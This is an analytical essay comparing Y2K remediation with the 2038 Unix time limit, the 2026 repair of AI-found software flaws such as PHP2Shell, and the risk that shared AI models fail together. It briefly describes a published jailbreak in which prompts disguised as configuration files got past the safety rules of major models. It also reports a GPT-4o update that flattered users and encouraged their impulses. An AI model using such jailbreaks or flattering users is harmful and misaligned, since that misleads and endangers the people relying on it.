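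Techniques de l'Ingénieur describes many scattered faults as more likely than a simultaneous worldwide breakdown. That seems the better forecast for ordinary computers, but for identical unrepaired devices the timing is worse than it was in 2000. Later time zones then had some warning from earlier ones, whereas the Unix count will reach its limit everywhere in the same second. In Tokyo it will be just after noon on a Tuesday, when factories and offices are open.

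### Why no government has organised the work

No government appears to have created a 2038 counterpart to the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. The simplest reason is that the date is still far away. In October 2026, the 2038 limit is as distant as the year 2000 was in September 1988, when federal standards still let agencies leave the century out of dates. Clinton created his council 23 months before the rollover, and the equivalent date for 2038 is February 2036. The 2038 repairs are well ahead of the Y2K effort at the same stage.

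Some owners will need more than 23 months, though. Umbelino estimates that replacing 50,000 fuel gauges would take three to six years, because each job needs permits, specialist technicians and an inspection. If it took six years, the work would have to start by January 2032. Before that, owners would need time to find out which gauges were faulty.

Ordinary upgrades also help explain why officials are calm. Among Debian users who share their statistics, 64-bit computers overtook 32-bit ones around October 2012, and only about 3 per cent of systems are still 32-bit. Most office computers in use in 2026 will be gone by 2038 whatever governments do, so an official who thinks mainly of laptops and servers has little reason to ask for a national programme. But upgrades do much less to protect industrial controllers, which owners expect to last for decades, or old programs and data that people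 copy onto new machines.

The memory of Y2K as a false alarm probably has some effect, but it is hard to measure. Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings. Umbelino mentions a senior official in Slovenia who was accused of exaggerating the danger and lost his job after the quiet rollover, which would make other officials cautious. The APNIC article calls Y2K a "non-event" and says, wrongly, that there was not much COBOL in 1999. Yet it urges operators to prepare for 2036 and 2038, so a low opinion of Y2K does not have to lead to inaction. The FreeBSD user who dismissed 2038 warnings as "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) had another reason, that developers had already repaired the major operating systems.

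The main obstacle to repairing old devices seems to be that no one is responsible for doing it. Umbelino's estimate for the fuel gauges is $1 billion to $1.8 billion, or $20,000 to $36,000 each. The manufacturer has already been paid, and the station owner may not know that the gauge has a defect. If the gauge fails to detect a leak, neighbours may suffer much of the damage. In a Network Time Foundation discussion of Umbelino's article, *Forward to the Past*, one participant asked how to make "funding authorities" aware of the risk and get them to pay.

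Thomas argued in 2017 that the risks from insecure software would keep growing because no deadline compelled anyone to act. The 2038 deadline has been public for decades, and the response has depended on who could fix the software. Developers of Linux, FreeBSD and Debian acted more than ten years early because they maintained the shared code and could fix it once for many users. Most owners of old devices cannot rewrite the software, and few people are asking them whether they are ready. Before 2000, auditors, regulators and large customers kept asking, so managers had less reason to wait.

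Governments could start with a 2038 version of the US purchasing rules of 1997. It would be useful now, because a fuel gauge installed in 2026 with a 15-year working life would still be in service in 2041. A manufacturer can choose 64-bit time cheaply when designing a new gauge, but replacing faulty gauges later means sending a technician to every tank.

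## The 2026 effort to repair software flaws found by AI

In 2026, banks, software companies and volunteers had to repair thousands of unrelated flaws without knowing how much time they had, whereas the 2038 defect is a single fault with a fixed date.

The effort began in April, when the AI company Anthropic described an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers can use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million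 times without detecting the flaw.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. It kept Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair its flaws first. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access.

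Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Partners could use the credits to look for flaws and write repairs, but not to pay volunteers for taking time off work.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders could not check this total, because publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic also did not say how many of the flaws the partners had fixed.

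In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company also promised to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

### Why repairs fell behind

Anthropic had also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it published much fuller figures for these. The search produced 23,019 possible flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical, and far fewer reached the end of the process:

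| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Model rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| It was real | 1,587 |
| It was real and as serious as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report of a high or critical flaw | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it | 75 |

Of the flaws that people checked, about nine in ten were real, but fewer than two-thirds were as serious as the model had estimated. If the unchecked flaws were similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious.

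People had to do most of the remaining work. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduced each flaw, reassessed its severity, checked for an existing fix and wrote a report. The project's maintainers, often volunteers, then had to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Many maintainers were already sorting through large numbers of poor bug reports written with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

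The number of patches was low partly because the update came only 45 days after the launch, and software companies usually allow 90 days before they publish a flaw. The backlog of nearly 3,900 flaws was also spread across more than 1,000 projects, an average of fewer than four each. At two weeks per flaw, a project with four would need about two months. But the flaws are unlikely to be spread evenly, and a project with 50 would need almost two years if its maintainers fixed them one at a time.

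Companies with their own programmers fixed flaws faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Business customers using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code.

OpenAI reached the same conclusion about patching, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reported in June. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which security engineers review the findings of AI models and help maintainers write the patches.

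A patch only protects systems on which it has been installed. Plex, which makes software for home media servers, released a fix in early August. In mid-October, a day after a researcher published an account of the flaws, attackers began breaking into servers that still lacked the fix, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. Shops had also failed to install CyberCash's free upgrade in 1999, but they had known the date by which they needed it.

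### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in (PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). The security company Wiz named the flaws PHP2Shell.

An outside audit had identified one of the flaws in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). PHP's security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing programs, creating new weaknesses or requiring changes to many add-ons maintained by others. The work kept stalling because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server.

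In August 2026 researchers at Calif, a security company working on an audit paid for by OpenAI, found that the danger was real. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that they used an AI model, but a person decided where to look. Wiz found the flaws separately with models from OpenAI and Google. It said one researcher had done in a week what would once have taken an expert team months. Qazinform's *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web* repeats this claim, but nobody outside Wiz has tested it. For the older flaw, AI mainly showed that a known repair had become urgent.

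PHP had few people to make that repair. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work, had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. In May, the foundation announced that it had won a grant for security work (PHP Foundation, 2026). A week before the release, Daubois (2026) was still asking companies for money in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. The foundation later called its delay "a structural failure" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites*, 2026).

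OpenAI said it had spent two months leading the researchers and security companies that prepared the response. They planned to publish on 22 October, but the flaws' reference numbers appeared online early, and PHP brought the release forward by a day. Tom's Hardware reports that a security firm had accidentally broken the embargo.

Many owners closed their sites rather than run them unpatched. The next day, 32 government services in Britain were unavailable and four were partly unavailable. A minister said this was mostly a precaution, according to Anews' *UK government reports disruption to 32 services amid cybersecurity issue* (2026). The Office for Budget Responsibility took its website down a week before the national budget. The French interior ministry and Finland's state computing service also took sites offline, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security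 threat* (2026). Australia's cyber agency closed the site that carried its advice on the flaws.

Owners who wanted to patch did not always know which equipment needed it, because manufacturers had built PHP into firewalls and other products that owners did not think of as web servers. A week after the release, the Dutch cyber security centre was tracking 757 products. It had confirmed that 218 were vulnerable and 144 had fixes, and it was still investigating 354. Tom's Hardware reported that nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations ran versions that the developers no longer supported.

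Wiz found that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67 per cent in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one such machine. In a wider count, about 29 million of 46 million servers were still vulnerable in early November, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). The companies that Wiz monitors had probably responded faster than most.

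### Millions of attempts and few confirmed break-ins

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patches. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. After the announcement, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours, according to LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue*.

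Few of the attempts seem to have worked. Germany's cyber security agency found the flaws harder to exploit than it had expected. On 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

The worst confirmed case came to light four days later. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. They then obtained a password for the internal directory of one US government-linked organisation. Investigators had trouble establishing causes, much as they had after the Y2K rollover. The security group Unit 42 linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government body, then withdrew the claim, according to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026).

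About three weeks after the patch, some experts told ITPro that people had overstated the threat. Daniel Card, a security consultant, had seen nothing to suggest mass exploitation. The doubters have better evidence than the Y2K sceptics had, because researchers could count the unrepaired machines. If 29 million servers were still vulnerable after two weeks of constant attempts to exploit them, and no one had confirmed a large-scale compromise, the patches cannot be the main reason for the lack of one.

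Anthropic's own tests also support the doubters. Mythos Preview found several flaws in the core of Linux, but after several thousand scans it could not use any of them to break in remotely, because Linux has other defences. A count of 10,000 serious flaws can therefore mislead, as did the early failure rates for embedded chips, in which every faulty chip counted as a broken machine. PHP's developers distinguished between a flaw and the risk it posed when they learned of another flaw that required a very unusual setup. They recommended a protective setting and left the repair for the next regular release, according to the project's *News Archive* (2026).

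But a quiet few weeks are weaker evidence here than they were in January 2000. Thieves have a reason to hide a break-in, which makes it harder to notice than an error in a payroll program. Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded a security company, said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that victims usually confirm break-ins weeks or months later. Attacks can also become easier over time. Hacktron, another security company, found that the leading AI models could adapt a PHP2Shell attack to a new target in hours. The freely available models it tested could not, though it expects them to improve.

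### Bank of America's repair bill

Bank of America gave one of the first public accounts of what a large company was spending on the repairs. On 14 October its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that the bank had taken on 1,000 contractors in the second quarter "to help us do the patching work". The contractors were still there, alongside 3,000 employees in the same area, according to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws*. TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* reported that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive thought his bank had "hundreds of people" doing similar work full time.

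The cost of the software repairs is much less clear than headlines implied. Moynihan told analysts that the bank had spent a "couple hundred million plus" in the third quarter, but this included compliance with money-laundering rules, over which regulators had just fined it $1.2 billion, and he did not say how much went to repairs. If each contractor cost $50,000 a quarter, the 1,000 contractors would account for $50 million of the total. The bank did not publish the number of flaws it had found or patched, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost per repair.

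Moynihan expected the spending to fall. "Once you patch, you don't have to patch as much," he said. John Strand, who owns a security company, disagreed in Global Security Mag's *Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch software vulnerabilities*. He compared Moynihan's view to an Easter egg hunt that ends when someone has found all the eggs, but programmers keep changing software and adding new flaws.

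Mozilla's experience supports Strand. It found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. Most of them had presumably been there during the earlier search. A bank that fixes every flaw on its list in 2026 may get a new list when the next model comes out.

In the same article, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, warned that a list of a bank's unrepaired flaws is a guide to attacking it, and that 1,000 outsiders now had access to such information. The Senate committee had worried about Y2K contractors for a similar reason.

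### The comparison with Y2K

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, called this a Y2K-level moment in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (2026). He argued that Y2K went well because people treated it as a shared problem with a hard deadline and put national resources behind it. He wanted governments to coordinate the protection of critical infrastructure in the same way, rather than leave each organization to protect itself.

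Mogull did not think companies could wait for governments, though. He told them to list the software they ran, then patch it faster, then divide their networks so that a break-in could not spread. The GAO gave federal agencies similar advice in 1997. The search for PHP inside firewalls suggests that many organisations still lacked a good inventory of their software.

Governments acted mostly by giving advice and setting rules. OpenAI told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about the PHP flaws the week before they became public, and the centre sent 50,000 notifications. America's National Security Agency told owners to replace unsupported versions of PHP or switch them off. The European Central Bank gave banks until the end of October to plan their defences against AI-enabled attacks, according to Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos*. ITPro's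 *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* reported that the US government banned exports of Mythos for three weeks.

AI companies did much of the coordinating, choosing who got the models and who heard about flaws early. They also sell the tools for finding and fixing those flaws, and Moynihan said banks had to be "mindful" of that. Anthropic itself suggested that it might eventually be better for an independent body to take over the work.

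The comparison with Y2K is weakest on the deadline. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Because this is one company's forecast and not a fixed date, nobody can plan backwards from it as the GAO did from 1 January 2000.

Programmers in the 1990s knew to search for dates, and they could test a repair by setting a clock forward. The flaws that AI models find have many causes, so there is no equivalent test. If a model finds nothing in a program, the program may still contain flaws that another model or another attempt could find.

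The biggest difference from Y2K is that attackers can exploit the flaws. In 1999 a company could publish a date fault without making it more dangerous, and Congress passed a law to encourage such disclosure. A security patch gives attackers clues to the flaw it removes, so the PHP group had to work in secret and small organisations heard last. The leak then left everyone with one day less to prepare, whereas the Y2K deadline was fixed.

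Attackers also make it riskier to wait for a failure and then repair it, because someone who has stolen a password can still use it long after the owner patches the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, an opinion article, therefore advises owners of exposed servers to also replace their passwords and keys, but says this is slow and can break other systems.

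## Whether failures of shared AI models can be prevented the same way

A company with an unsafe copy of PHP could install the patch itself. A company that uses an AI model over the internet usually has no copy to patch, because the provider runs the model and serves many other customers with it. Those customers can fail together in four ways:

- The provider goes offline.
- The model makes the same error for everyone.
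- An attack that works on one copy works on every copy.
- The provider updates the model and its behaviour changes.

### Ten firms and one shared cause

Suppose ten firms each have a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose all ten firms use the same AI model, which accounts for a tenth of each firm's risk. The model fails on 0.1 per cent of days, and all ten firms fail when it does. Each firm's total risk is still about 1 per cent a day, but the chance that all ten fail together is now about 0.001, or once in a little under three years. No firm could see the difference in its own records, because it would expect three or four failures a year in either case.

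The usual precautions do little to prevent joint failures. In an example with invented numbers, if every firm halves the risk from its own causes, its total risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.55 per cent, but the chance of a joint failure stays at 0.1 per cent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same point with more elaborate models, also using invented numbers. Redundancy and early detection reduce the risks particular to one firm, but the shared risk falls only if the firms change what they share.

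Moving five of the ten firms to a second model could make it rarer for all ten to fail together. If each model fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the other, all ten firms fail together on about one day in a million, but five fail together on about one day in 500. This is worthwhile for a country that could cope with losing half its banks for a day but not all of them, provided the two models really do fail independently.

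### When the provider goes offline

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had outages within about half an hour, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Cursor, a programming tool that uses models from several providers, also had problems, which it blamed on Grok and Claude. OpenAI attributed its failure to a routing error, and SpaceX attributed Grok's to an outage at a computing centre in Memphis. Nobody published a common cause, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

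Models from one provider are more clearly linked. Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API* reports that Anthropic investigated errors in four Claude models at once on 24 August. A customer who kept an older Claude model as a backup could have had trouble with both the main model and the backup. Schoon's (2026) *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage* reports that Anthropic confirmed another partial outage on 29 September. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* describes OpenAI's fourth disruption in four days, in July 2026, and mentions one in June 2025 that lasted more than ten hours.

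Providers' own backups can also fail together. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* explains how maintenance on one database made both of its replicas, the copies that answer requests for data, fail at the same time. The database supported the service that checks users' identities across all OpenAI's products, and at the worst point 75 per cent of ChatGPT requests failed. Some causes lie outside the AI company. TRT Haber's *Küresel çapta kesinti* linked one Claude outage to failures in Microsoft's services.

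An outage is at least obvious, and most end within hours. A company can prepare by keeping a second provider or having staff do the work by hand. Operators in Kazakhstan could run a power station by hand in January 2000 because they still knew how, but falling back on manual work may get harder with time. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people lose skills as they rely on AI, so financial firms cannot return to human judgment as easily as they left it.

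### When different models give the same wrong answer

If all models made different mistakes, a company could catch most errors by asking several. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make different mistakes, using answers from more than 350 of them. In one dataset, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and in another, 71 models answered 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

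In the larger group of models, the average pair agreed on 42 per cent of these questions, compared with about 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Competition between providers may therefore give customers less variety as the models improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) applies this concern to finance, where firms that adopt similar models for trading and risk management may start to behave alike.

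Random guessing is a low baseline for how often two models agree when both are wrong, as Kim and colleagues partly concede. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and a well-informed person would fall for those too. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a second model that gives the same wrong answer cannot catch the first one's mistake.

More recent models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Questions that only one or two models missed may inflate this figure, depending on how it was averaged.

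Their test of majority voting is more convincing. The best model answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 models was right on only 84.3 per cent, worse than four of the models on their own. The average model scored about 75 per cent. If 15 such models had made independent errors, a majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a lawyer would have had no way of knowing which one.

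AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the squared error by only about 15 per cent. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by about 53 per cent. Correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from a different study, so the comparison is rough.

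The same weakness affects systems in which AI agents check one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can all fail on the same input. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. A second AI model is therefore less independent than the outside reviewer that checked the Customs Service's Y2K repairs.

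It is less settled whether shared errors harm the people they affect. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, around 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used one model, the same quarter of applicants would get every interview and the other 75 per cent would get none.

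But firms that compete for the same few people eventually have to make offers to others. When the researchers simulated this too, applicants who found jobs did best, on average, if every firm used the same model, because the favoured ones could choose among many offers. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes people more likely to be shut out completely. Raghavan's doubts deserve some weight because he co-wrote the 2021 paper that first set out the dangers formally.

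Developers could also try to train models that make different mistakes, which is the aim of *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). A customer would still need evidence that two models made different mistakes on the customer's tasks.

### When one attack works on every copy

An attacker can rent the same model as the intended victim and practise on it in private. In April 2025 the security company HiddenLayer published a way of writing prompts to resemble configuration files, which it said could get round the safety rules of models from all the major AI companies. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in making them sound alarming. If its claim was right, a customer that used models from two of these companies would have been exposed to the same attack through both.

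Having one central copy also makes defence easier. Once a provider knows about an attack, it can try to block the attack for every customer at once, while PHP's developers had to wait for millions of owners to install a patch. Models that anyone can download lack this advantage, because their owners have separate copies, some of which nobody will update.

### When an update goes wrong

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that it had no specific test for flattery and that its measurements before the release had generally looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

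On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out the best-known faulty update of recent years, which did not involve AI models. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 per cent of the total, but these included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but that did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

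An AI provider can restore the old version of a model remotely, so this part of the repair should be quicker. Finding out what the bad version did in the meantime may be harder. Unlike a crashed computer, a model that has become too agreeable keeps making decisions, and it might approve loans for three days before anyone notices.

CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages. AI providers can do the same, so that most customers get an early warning, as California did from New Zealand on 31 December 1999. The GPT-4o case suggests that a trial on a small group is not enough if the testers measure the wrong thing. OpenAI had tried the update on some users, and they seemed to like it.

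### What writers take from Y2K

Writing about CrowdStrike, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, asked how anyone could think the world was ready for human-level AI if one bug could disable airlines, banks and shops. Others have made similar arguments from Y2K. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) argues that people should worry less about the end of the world and more about AI that companies are building into infrastructure to save money. Even someone who refuses to use AI may come to depend on it, as people who never touched a computer depended on systems that stored years as two digits.

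Other writers cite Y2K to play down the danger. Noll (2026), in *Do I Worry about AI?*, lists Y2K among past innovations and scares, and says he is more worried by people's "natural stupidity". The Palo Alto Daily Post's *Hype about AI is overblown* (2023) recalls the "hysteria" of 1998 and 1999. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the bug was real but blames fear for a "spending frenzy" that he thinks companies are now repeating with AI.

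People can want precautions with AI whether they think the Y2K danger was real or imaginary. Noonan thought it was imaginary but took the danger from AI seriously. In *ai is the y2k crisis only this time its real*, she wanted the public to focus on AI "as if this is Y2K, only real".

The quiet rollover was weak evidence even about Y2K, so none of these writers can settle much by pointing to it. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, an online post about Thomas's lecture, is more useful because it and the comments below it discuss why the repairs worked. The suggested reasons are that the date bug had no adversary, the work had a definite end, and people could change a clock to see what would happen. The post's author hoped that preventing AI with harmful goals would be more like Y2K than like the response to COVID, but these reasons give that hope little support.

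### Which conditions still hold

The table compares seven conditions that made Y2K manageable. "Owner" means the organisation that uses the system. The entries are judgements about the typical case.

| Condition | Y2K | 2038 limit | Flaws found by AI | Provider offline | Same error | Shared attack | Bad update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known defect | Yes | Yes | After discovery | Rarely | Sometimes | After discovery | Rarely |
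| Fixed date | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Provider chooses |
| Testable correct behaviour | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Owner able to repair | Usually | Often not | If a patch exists | No | No | Rarely | No |
| No adversary | Yes | Mostly | No | Usually | Usually | No | Usually |
| Shared interest | Strong | Weaker | Strong among defenders | Moderate | Weak | Strong among defenders | Moderate |
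| Repair that lasts | Depends on method | Yes, with 64-bit time | Until the next flaw | For that cause | Until the next version | Until the next attack | Until the next update |

The 2038 limit is the closest technical match to Y2K. An outage is the easiest of the four model failures to prepare for, because everyone agrees on what it looks like and a customer can arrange a substitute without understanding the cause.

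The International Y2K Cooperation Center said countries worked together out of shared interest, for two main reasons. Y2K was a "common menace", so every country could save money by learning from the others. Countries also depended on one another, so a country that had repaired its own systems could still suffer if its suppliers had not. The fixed deadline made both reasons urgent.

The first reason applies to everyone who uses a popular AI model, but only if they know they share a problem. A hospital in Oslo and a law firm in Bogotá may get the same kind of wrong answer without either learning of the other's. The second reason applies too, as Cursor's customers discovered in September. But AI providers are rivals, and one company's outage may bring customers to another. No bank hoped to gain from a competitor's date errors in quite the same way, because it might have been waiting for a payment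 from that competitor.

### Methods that could transfer

Many Y2K methods can be applied to faults other than date bugs. An organisation could list the tasks that rely on AI, the supplier of each AI product and the model behind it. If it didn't record the models, it might buy three products from three suppliers and discover only during an outage that all three use Claude.

Banks could also run tests together, spending a day without their main AI provider much as power companies practised working without telephones in 1999. They might find that the backup provider cannot handle the extra traffic or that staff no longer remember how to check a loan application themselves.

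Companies could share their test results for AI models under legal protection, as Congress allowed them to do with Y2K information in 1998. The Cooperation Center's experience suggests that specific results are the most useful. People with access to private lists of tested medical devices could focus their work better, while confidential reports on whole airports were usually no more accurate than public information. A report that a certain version of a model misreads a certain drug label would be worth sharing, unlike a general statement that a hospital uses AI safely.

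Shared monitoring would be easy to start. Kim and colleagues point out that organisations that rank AI models already have many models' answers to the same questions, so they could publish how often each pair makes the same mistake. A company could then choose a backup model whose mistakes differ from those of its main one.

Organizations would not automatically apply these methods to shared AI models. The National Academies' study found that the US Air Force made little formal effort to use its Y2K work against other threats to its computers, although many of its managers saw the connection.

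### The trouble with undefined answers

The case against copying Y2K remediation is that its methods depended on knowing the date of the problem and what a correct system would do. A programmer testing a pension program knew the right age for someone born in 1935, whereas a doctor who asks an AI model to summarise a patient's notes may accept many different summaries, and two doctors may disagree about which are good enough.

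The Colombian study shows how much work it takes to define correct answers. Students and lawyers wrote 1,084 questions, and experts reviewed them in several stages. The final set had 1,042 questions, 93 per cent of which had needed at least one edit. One faulty question remained, with an answer that read "thirty percent (10%)". The test covers one country's law, and a new court ruling can make part of it out of date.

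Written answers were also harder to score than multiple-choice ones. No model scored above about 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers, and only about half the laws the models cited were the right ones. A company that relied on the multiple-choice scores would have been far too confident in the models.

Without a clear test, preventive work can also go on endlessly, as the Air Force's Y2K work nearly did. One of its managers told the National Academies' researchers that "if you could theorize a problem you had to go after it". Anyone can theorise an error in an AI model, so under the same rule there would be no clear point at which to stop.

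This objection is strong for shared errors but weaker for the other failures. A company can tell that its provider is offline without defining a perfect answer. It can also check an update by running the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past cases and reviewing those where the answers differ. This comparison would miss errors that both versions make, but it would probably catch a sudden change like the one in GPT-4o if the cases included the kind of conversation affected.

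### Whether lawmakers can supply a deadline

Lawmakers can set a deadline where none exists. The European Union tried this with its AI Act, one of two laws that *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) examines as protection against AI failures that spread through a whole system. From 2 August 2026, the Act was supposed to impose most of its duties on providers and users of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants.

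Six days before that date, an amending law came into force and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives these dates. Nobody could have postponed 1 January 2000. Because the delay gave more time to companies that had waited and did not reward those that had finished preparing early, more companies may decide to wait next time.

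The European Commission proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. The EU had set a deadline before anyone had finished defining the work, which is the same difficulty the objectors raise about correct answers.

Encryption is a more encouraging example. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects payments and messages, but nobody knows when one will exist. In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to identify by 2028 which systems they need to change, to change the most important by 2031 and to finish by 2035. Officials could move these dates, but engineers can already check whether a system uses one of the replacement methods that the US standards agency published in August 2024.

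Like the GAO's Y2K schedule, the encryption deadlines begin with an inventory and set a final date to plan backwards from. The uncertainty about quantum computers remains, and an attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it later, but the deadlines give managers definite tasks, which most AI safety deadlines do not.

A government could set similarly definite tasks for AI. It could give banks and hospitals one deadline to list the models they depend on and another to show that they can work for a day without their main provider. It could require providers to keep the previous version of a model available for several months after an update. Inspectors could check these tasks without judging whether a model's answers were correct. A deadline for eliminating shared errors would be much less useful, because nobody could tell whether a provider had met it.
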